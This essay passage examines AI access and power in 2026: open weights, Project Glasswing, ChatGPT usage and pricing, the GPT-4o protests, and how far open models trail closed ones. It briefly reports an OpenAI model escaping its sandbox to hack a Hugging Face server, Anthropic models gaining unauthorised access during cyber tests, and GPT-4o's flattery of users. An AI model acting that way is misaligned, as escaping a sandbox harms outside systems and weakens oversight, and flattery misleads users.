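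Amodei's second fear is misuse. He says open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because it is hard to add guardrails to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He writes that the tests should show whether open models are more dangerous. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to that much because it has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

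The same test could be much harder for an open model to pass. If a closed model gives testers dangerous help, its maker can put filters around it and try again. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. Testing could therefore prevent the release of the strongest open models even without a formal ban. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. The fairness of his proposal depends partly on whether such methods work.

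He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But he disputes their claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

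### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already kept one of its models from the public that spring. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's makers didn't intend. A draft blog post about Mythos had leaked earlier through a misconfigured content system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

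Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists who got the model instead. The 11 launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

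Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers fixed all of these before the announcement.

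Mythos acquired this skill through its general ability to reason and write code, so a company can't easily remove the dangerous part and sell the rest. Both a bank and an attacker could use the model to find the same flaw in the bank's software. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to release models of that class with safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

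People outside the project could benefit without using Mythos, because a fix to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it. The same is true of the drug-discovery tool in Seger and colleagues' example. But Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and at least four of the launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or announced plans to. A small software company that wanted the model had no obvious way to make Anthropic provide it.

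Access has since widened. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who apply and qualify. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

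### Altman's reply

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Altman accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. On the Core Memory podcast, he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on people and then offers them a bomb shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him as saying that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group. He granted that some of their safety concerns were legitimate, but thought fear was the most effective way for people who consider themselves "the trustworthy people" to justify their control.

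The $100 million in the joke was the value of the free use Anthropic was offering, not a price it was charging. Altman's complaint about choosing customers is stronger, because a company that decides who may use the best security tool has power over everyone who needs it, whatever its motives. But the danger could be real even if Anthropic also enjoyed the publicity, and the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux were certainly real.

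In an October interview with Politico, Altman defended a more precise position, distinguishing "bounded risks", which people understand and can accept in return for AI's benefits, from catastrophic risks, which they shouldn't accept. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wouldn't give up broad access even for a world without major hacks or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He said that shutting people out was another way for things to go horribly wrong, because they would lose the control over the future that they ought to have.

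This is a good reply to anyone who wants to prevent every misuse of AI, but Anthropic doesn't ask for that, and it sells most of its models to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic agree in principle on catastrophic risks. Altman had already accepted in *Our principles* that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. In September he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on.

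They disagree more about who should decide which risks are bounded and which are catastrophic. Amodei has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could require audits and tests, and block or reverse the release of a model that failed them. OpenAI supports compulsory federal evaluations but has not asked for a regulator with that much power. If AI companies make the decision, people depend on each company's judgement about risks it has a financial reason to underestimate. Giving the decision to a regulator would take some of that power from companies, but it would also give officials a great deal of power.

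### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. By May 22, about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day as defenders. But Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that people struggled to verify, disclose and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. A flaw can be exploited until it is fixed, so the value of the head start depends on how many flaws people can fix before attackers catch up.

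A company that restricts its own models doesn't stop other companies from offering similar ones. In June, Anthropic switched off two of its models because of a government order, but protested that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question. The Next Web observed that the signatories argued for open weights in July on the same grounds, that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published that summer, gives the slogan version, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The slogan fits Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could copy before a ban, better than it fits Mythos, whose weights a criminal would have to steal.

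A model can cause harm even when a company keeps it in-house. During a benchmark test, an older OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and hacked into a Hugging Face server, which Altman called the worst accident OpenAI had seen. Anthropic later found four cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mishcon de Reya thinks the Hugging Face incident counts against a walled-garden approach. It shows that restricting customers isn't enough, though few people would conclude that OpenAI should have given everyone that model. A regulator that only checked models before release could also miss such an accident. In August OpenAI asked California to go beyond its existing safety law and require monitoring of models during development, which is better suited to this problem.

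The repairs to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux give some support to Altman's optimism about defenders and Barak's expectation that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. But the maintainers made those repairs before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the repairs are weak evidence about what would happen if both sides got such a model on the same day.

Software is easier to defend than people's bodies. A website's owner can often install a fix within minutes. Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, was exceptionally fast, but most Americans still had to wait until 2021 for their first dose.

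## Whether using a model gives people power over its maker

Having an account with an AI company doesn't give users a vote on what it does, but they might gain influence indirectly. AI could make ordinary people wealthier and better informed, and so harder to ignore. Customers could also leave for a rival, or complain until the company gives way. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot.

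### What people use ChatGPT for

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's own economists, working with David Deming of Harvard. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Software sorted 1.5 million conversations by topic and purpose, so the researchers didn't read anyone's messages.

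People mostly used ChatGPT for everyday matters. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% gave the model a task, and 11% were for self-expression and play. The early gender gap also closed. Among users whose names suggested a gender, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025.

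These results support the part of OpenAI's case that concerns ordinary life. Many people now have something like the tenant's free legal adviser. But the study covered only consumer plans, which leaves out company accounts and the API, where the heaviest users are. It also counted messages without measuring outcomes, such as whether a tenant who asked about a lease won the dispute.

Use has grown a great deal since. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve pays (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

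### Who gains most

OpenAI says poorer countries are catching up. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in a ranking of countries by messages per person during the second quarter of 2026.

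Relative growth can be misleading when countries start from different levels. If use rises from 1% to 4% of people in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, it has quadrupled in the first and only doubled in the second, yet the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 36. Microsoft measured use of all AI tools, not just ChatGPT, and found that the gap between richer and poorer countries widened in the second half of 2025. By then, about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones. Poorer countries may have narrowed the gap in 2026, but OpenAI's rankings don't establish that.

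Within countries, Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Most people earn under $100,000, so OpenAI's observation that more of its users earn below that amount than above it is weak evidence that people use it equally across incomes. Among companies, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that more than half of large ones used some form of AI in 2025, compared with about one in six small ones.

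Altman nevertheless expects small firms to do very well. In August he predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", though SiliconANGLE reported that he now thinks it will come more slowly than he once believed. In September he told Axios that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". One of his examples was a person who built software with an earlier model and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total. Few people would have paid engineers to write software for so few customers, but a business that small can make sense if AI writes the software for almost nothing.

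The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compared the prediction with official figures. Americans filed more than three million applications to start a business in the first half of 2026, the most for any January to June since the Census Bureau's records began in 2005. AI may be adding to the rise but didn't start it, because it began during the COVID-19 pandemic, years before chatbots were very useful. Applications are also cheap to file, and the article found no evidence on how many of the new businesses last a year or what they earn.

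An experiment in Kenya suggests the gains will be uneven. The economist Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave several hundred small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no effect on their average performance. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they took on harder problems and chose worse advice. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which is very weak by today's standards, so a current model might help struggling owners more.

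Prosperous small firms can acquire political influence. In July, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to crack down on open models. They were defending their access to AI against the government, and they had some influence because they employ people and raise money. This is the best evidence that wide use creates new centres of power. But a business built on OpenAI's API still has to accept OpenAI's prices and its dates for retiring models.

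### Falling prices and unequal quantities

The price of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Altman estimated in *Three Observations* that it falls about tenfold every year. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024.

Prices kept falling in 2026. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar announced that the company had cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (the text it writes). In September OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company.

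The price of the best model hasn't followed the same path. Yotta Labs notes that GPT-6 Astra came out in September at double the list price of OpenAI's previous flagship. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a fifth cheaper but still well above the older price. People who can wait pay much less for similar performance. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra performance", and it costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra did. But a customer who always wants the strongest model has to keep paying the higher price.

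ChatGPT's free plan has become far more generous. In early 2026 it allowed ten messages every five hours, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026). In August OpenAI made text chats unlimited, as it announced in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and gave free users the Luna model. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* points out that Luna was the smallest of the GPT-5.6 family, and that using other features still counts against separate limits. These are the plans for individuals as they stood in autumn 2026:

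| Plan | Monthly price in the US | What the customer gets | Voice conversations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chats with a small model; limited files, images and agents | Limited, with a smaller voice model |
| Go | $8 | As above, with more uploads and images | Up to 3 hours, with a smaller voice model |
| Plus | $20 | A stronger model and more use of agents | Up to 3 hours |
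| Pro 100 | $100 | More use of the strongest models | Up to 15 hours |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More again | Unlimited |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance, and the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra | Not separately published |

An example shows how much the quantities differ. Suppose a free user sends 30 messages a day. That is a lot. In 2025, when more than 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, as Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports, the average was under four a day. For each message, the model reads 1,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and writes 500. Over 30 days it reads 0.9 million tokens and writes 0.45 million. At the API price of GPT-6 Luna, the month's use would be worth

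*0.9 × $0.10 + 0.45 × $0.50 ≈ $0.32*

OpenAI's late-November price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same month of conversation would cost $25.20.

Now suppose a firm with 100 employees spends $100,000 a month on Astra, or $1,000 per employee. If its models read and write in the same proportion, it can buy

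*$100,000 ÷ $25.20 ≈ 3,970*

times as much work as the free user gets, or about 40 times as much per employee, all of it from a much better model. It could stretch the money further by reusing documents, because OpenAI charges 40 cents instead of $8 per million tokens for text that a model has recently processed. (The firm and the user are invented, but the prices are real.)

For conversation alone, the gap isn't very worrying. Many people could afford $25 a month, and nobody can read and type much faster than they already do. The firm's advantage comes from agents, which carry out long tasks without anyone typing. Friar writes that agents account for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff use in a week. A tenant and a landlord may both get a good letter from a chatbot, but a landlord with 5,000 flats can also have agents read every lease, compare the tenants' payment records and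 prepare a hundred court cases overnight.

### Who decides when compute is scarce

Altman's solution to unequal quantities is to build more. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. His main argument, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, is that with 10 gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. If compute is limited, he argued, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and since nobody wants to make that choice, "let's go build."

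It's a good argument for building data centres. A shortage forces someone to go without, and new supply can prevent a fight over who. But OpenAI already makes such choices, and building more can't end them, because the same chips could be used to tutor students, train the next model or run agents for a bank. Altman expects nearly everyone to want more AI working for them, so demand may grow as fast as supply.

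OpenAI's current plans show how it allocates access. Free users get the small model. The standard business plan gives each user 15 messages a month with GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI's most thorough version of Astra for chat, while the premium plan allows 50 a week. This autumn, OpenAI reduced the allowance on its $200 plan but kept the price the same. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the change to "increasingly efficient models". Existing subscribers kept the old allowance until October 29, and could accept the lower one, upgrade or cancel.

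Every seller of something scarce has to ration it somehow. One advantage of charging for it is that a paying customer doesn't need to persuade OpenAI that their project is worthwhile. Altman had this in mind in March 2026 when he spoke of selling intelligence "on a meter" for people to use as they wish. A metered seller offers every unit on the same terms, but rich customers can buy more units.

Societies don't usually leave such choices to the seller when the stakes are high. Doctors allocate donated organs by medical need and the chance of success, under rules that patients can read. In a power shortage, grid operators try to keep hospitals supplied. If Altman is right that limited compute might one day force a choice between curing cancer and giving every child a tutor, the public has at least as strong an interest in that decision. At present, OpenAI's executives and the customers who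 can outbid others make it. A cancer researcher turned down by OpenAI could try another company with compute, such as Google, but no public body could require either company to help.

### Whether customers can leave

OpenAI's users have alternatives, and many have taken them. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reported that Google's Gemini was gaining a larger share of weekly app downloads in late 2025. Elfsight, a software vendor that compiles statistics, puts ChatGPT at about 80% of web traffic to chatbots in 2026 but under half of mobile use. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) treats the delay as the first real sign that OpenAI was falling short of its own user forecasts.

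Free users have gained from this competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interpreted the unlimited chats as an attempt to keep people from moving to competitors. On that reading, users didn't have to write to OpenAI or organise a boycott, because the company could see that they had alternatives.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed corporate customers in 2025 and found that 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share of their spending had fallen from half to a quarter in under two years. Firms can keep their existing software on one supplier's models and still punish that supplier by giving new work to a rival.

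They may be doing so again. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below its target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blamed customers for not spending more after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter, so it needs investors, and investors watch sales. Customers have power over a company in this position.

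Customers with large budgets have most of that power. If a million Plus subscribers left in protest, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about half a percent of its revenue. The invented firm with 100 employees spends as much as 5,000 Plus subscribers. OpenAI loses no subscription revenue when free users leave, but it still wants to keep them because they bring advertising revenue, a large audience and, unless they opt out, conversations to train on.

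Leaving also becomes harder with time. In OpenAI's data from June, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. ChatGPT also remembers details about its users, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* advertises a longer memory as a reason to pay. A rival starts without those details. Competitors have an incentive to make switching easier. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool that lets people bring over what another chatbot has remembered, but business customers have far more to transfer.

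The boycott over OpenAI's military contract is the clearest case of users trying to influence a decision unrelated to the product. On February 28, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the usual rate, according to the market researcher Sensor Tower. Within days, Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and made it look "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added language against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Users were only partly responsible for the new terms, because some of OpenAI's employees, who are harder to replace than subscribers, had also objected. OpenAI kept the contract, and ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users by December.

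### The GPT-4o protests

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year after its release in May 2024. People liked it, some very much, and OpenAI responded to their complaints about it in three ways.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. The model praised bad business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a later review, OpenAI found that it hadn't specifically tested for flattery. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

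According to the review, a likely cause was that OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Users had therefore influenced the model in two opposite ways. They unknowingly helped to make it flattering through their ratings, and then they objected to the result. Objecting is closer to what people mean by having a say, but its influence depended on OpenAI's willingness to listen.

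In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the older model, while others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to restore it for paying customers, but free users didn't get it back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake and said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model.

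OpenAI had a commercial reason to give way. Growth in weekly users slowed after the launch of GPT-5, partly because of complaints about the new model, according to The Information, cited in IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026). Keeping an old model available for subscribers was a small concession compared with slower growth.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so only two weeks later, on February 13. The model's admirers protested again, with petitions and social media campaigns, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

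OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. Faisal gives more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers for that February, so 0.1% of all users would be nearly 2% of subscribers, and possibly several hundred thousand people. They were still a small minority, and keeping an old model available takes chips and staff time that OpenAI could use for something else.

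OpenAI may also have been right to resist the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o's warmth, because that warmth may have been dangerous for others. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. A regulator might well have made the same decision, but it would have had to hear both groups and publish its reasons, and the losing side could have appealed.

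The GPT-4o cases are some evidence that iterative deployment gives the public influence. In April 2025, after OpenAI's internal testers had failed to stop the release of a flattering model, millions of users noticed the fault and got it fixed within days, much faster than any legislature could have acted. Nobody outside OpenAI could have objected if the company had used the model only in private.

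But users only reacted to what OpenAI had already done. They succeeded when OpenAI agreed that it had made an error or had little to lose by giving in, and failed once it had firmly decided to move on. They had no say in what GPT-5 would be like or how much compute OpenAI should spend on its successor. Anyone with a copy of GPT-4o's weights could have kept using the model, but OpenAI had never published them.

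## How far public models trail what the companies hold

Sharing AI disperses power only if people can use something close to the best model that anyone holds. On August 5, 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI can't take back the copies that people downloaded, but a private copy gives its owner little power against a company whose own model is far better.

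### OpenAI's open-weight models

Both gpt-oss models work only with text and reason through a problem before they answer. They use a design called mixture of experts. Each of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small networks, or experts, and a router picks four of them to process each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so it runs much faster than it would if it used them all. The smaller model has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters per token.

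OpenAI also compressed the weights. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but OpenAI stored the experts, which hold more than 90% of the parameters, at 4.25 bits per parameter and did the later stages of training with the weights in that form. It released both models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the software without paying or asking permission.

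OpenAI's *gpt-oss 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of the launch post, rated the larger model about level with o4-mini and the smaller one with o3-mini. OpenAI had released these two small reasoning models that same year, o4-mini in April and o3-mini in January. The larger gpt-oss model beat o4-mini at competition mathematics and health questions but was worse at recalling facts. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with OpenAI's larger o3 for comparison where the company gave a figure.

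| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, average of 14 languages | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| The same test in French | 80.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 90.6 |
| The same test in Yoruba | 50.1 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Short factual questions, without web search | 6.7 | 16.8 | – | 23.4 | – |
| Facts about people, without web search | 15.5 | 29.8 | – | 35.6 | – |

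OpenAI hoped its open-weight gpt-oss models would help people in emerging markets. But gpt-oss-120b trailed o3 by 6 points in French and by almost 16 in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. A Nigerian clinic working in Yoruba would therefore lose more quality by running a private copy instead of using o3 than a French clinic would.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker with a large budget could make it. It trained versions to comply with any request and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tests. Even these versions stayed below "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. Outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Moonshot's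 Kimi K2, did nearly as well on most of the biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already get.

The first of these tests limits what OpenAI can publish as its models improve. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology from the start. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra in the company's top category, "Critical", for cybersecurity. Unless someone invents safeguards that still work on a downloaded copy, OpenAI's published models will fall further behind the ones it sells. The second test makes publishing easier, because each strong open-weight model from a rival helps justify the next one.

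OpenAI published the tokenizer and code for running the models but withheld the training code and the training data, which it describes only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Such omissions are normal. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none gave the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

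Repeating the work would also take a lot of compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 12 weeks on 1,000 of them. That figure excludes the compute for failed experiments and for the larger models, including o3, whose techniques OpenAI drew on. Altman called gpt-oss "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI explained its aims in a separate post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It wanted AI to be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". It also wanted other countries to build on American models, and described AI models as a form of soft power. A government or hospital that couldn't legally send its data abroad could run gpt-oss on its own machines. OpenAI thought its open models and its paid, closed models could complement each other, and Greg Brockman described them the same way. In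 the launch post, OpenAI recommended the paid API to customers who wanted to process images or use its built-in tools.

That makes business sense. A bank might use gpt-oss on confidential records and pay for a stronger model elsewhere. But a free model that complements a paid one does little to hold down the paid model's price. Customers gain bargaining power when the free model can replace the paid one, and OpenAI made that harder two days later by releasing GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored GPT-5 about 7 points above o3 on its general index of ability, and gpt-oss-120b had not matched even o3 on most of OpenAI's tests.

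OpenAI has since published the weights of a few specialised models. In October 2025, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presented versions of both gpt-oss models that check messages against a safety policy written by the developer. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) added Privacy Filter, which finds and masks personal data. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data*. Neither release is a general-purpose assistant, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have released one with open weights since gpt-oss. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture by Lambert (2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight models on which gpt-oss is the only OpenAI entry.

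People still use gpt-oss, partly because it is cheap. On December 6, overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) listed gpt-oss-20b as the cheapest of OpenAI's 59 models on the OpenRouter marketplace, at 3 cents per million input tokens. The newest, GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, was closed and cost $2. But OpenAI's best downloadable general-purpose model is roughly as good as one it was selling almost 20 months ago. Anyone who wants a stronger downloadable model has to get it from another company, such as Moonshot or Amazon.

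### Who can run a copy

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while it runs, so the number of parameters and the space each one takes largely determine who can use them. For gpt-oss-120b the calculation is

*117 billion parameters × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 62 billion bytes, or 62 gigabytes*

The real file is about 65 gigabytes because OpenAI left a small part of the model uncompressed. It fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, with some room for the text the model is processing. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would have needed 234 gigabytes and at least three such chips. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory required, because the router may use any expert at any moment.

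The same calculation gives about 11 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b, which a good laptop can manage. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) measured peak memory use of about 80 gigabytes for the larger model and 16 for the smaller, so neither machine would have much memory to spare. For several thousand dollars, a small business could buy a desktop computer able to run the larger model. The business would have to solve its own technical problems, because OpenAI gives no support to people who run the weights themselves.

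Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 24 times as large. At the same compression it would need

*2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,490 billion bytes, or 1,490 gigabytes*

That would fill at least 19 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the buyer would need three servers, and at roughly $25,000 a chip, the 24 chips alone would cost $600,000. Newer chips hold more memory, so a buyer would need fewer, but each costs more. A university, a large company or a government can afford this, as can the cloud companies that rent the model out, but a household or a small charity can't. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models of early 2025 needed $200,000 to $300,000 worth of chips, so the strongest open weights have become harder for individuals and small organizations to afford, even as they have improved.

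People who insist on using their own hardware therefore trail by more than the usual comparisons suggest. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model able to run on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on a widely used index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A model a year behind the frontier can still be very useful, but its owner would be bargaining with a company that had since improved its own models several times.

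### Open-weight models against closed ones

The gap is smaller for people who use open-weight models through a host. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

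This measure changes even when no one releases anything. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it has fallen another day behind every day since. The measure also gives only the time since a closed model passed 337 points. Nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it reported that the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

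*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models from four months before it. The second was an attack on a simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that these results didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

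The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which was released in June. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were much further behind on the ones with private questions.

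| Who measured | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
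| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

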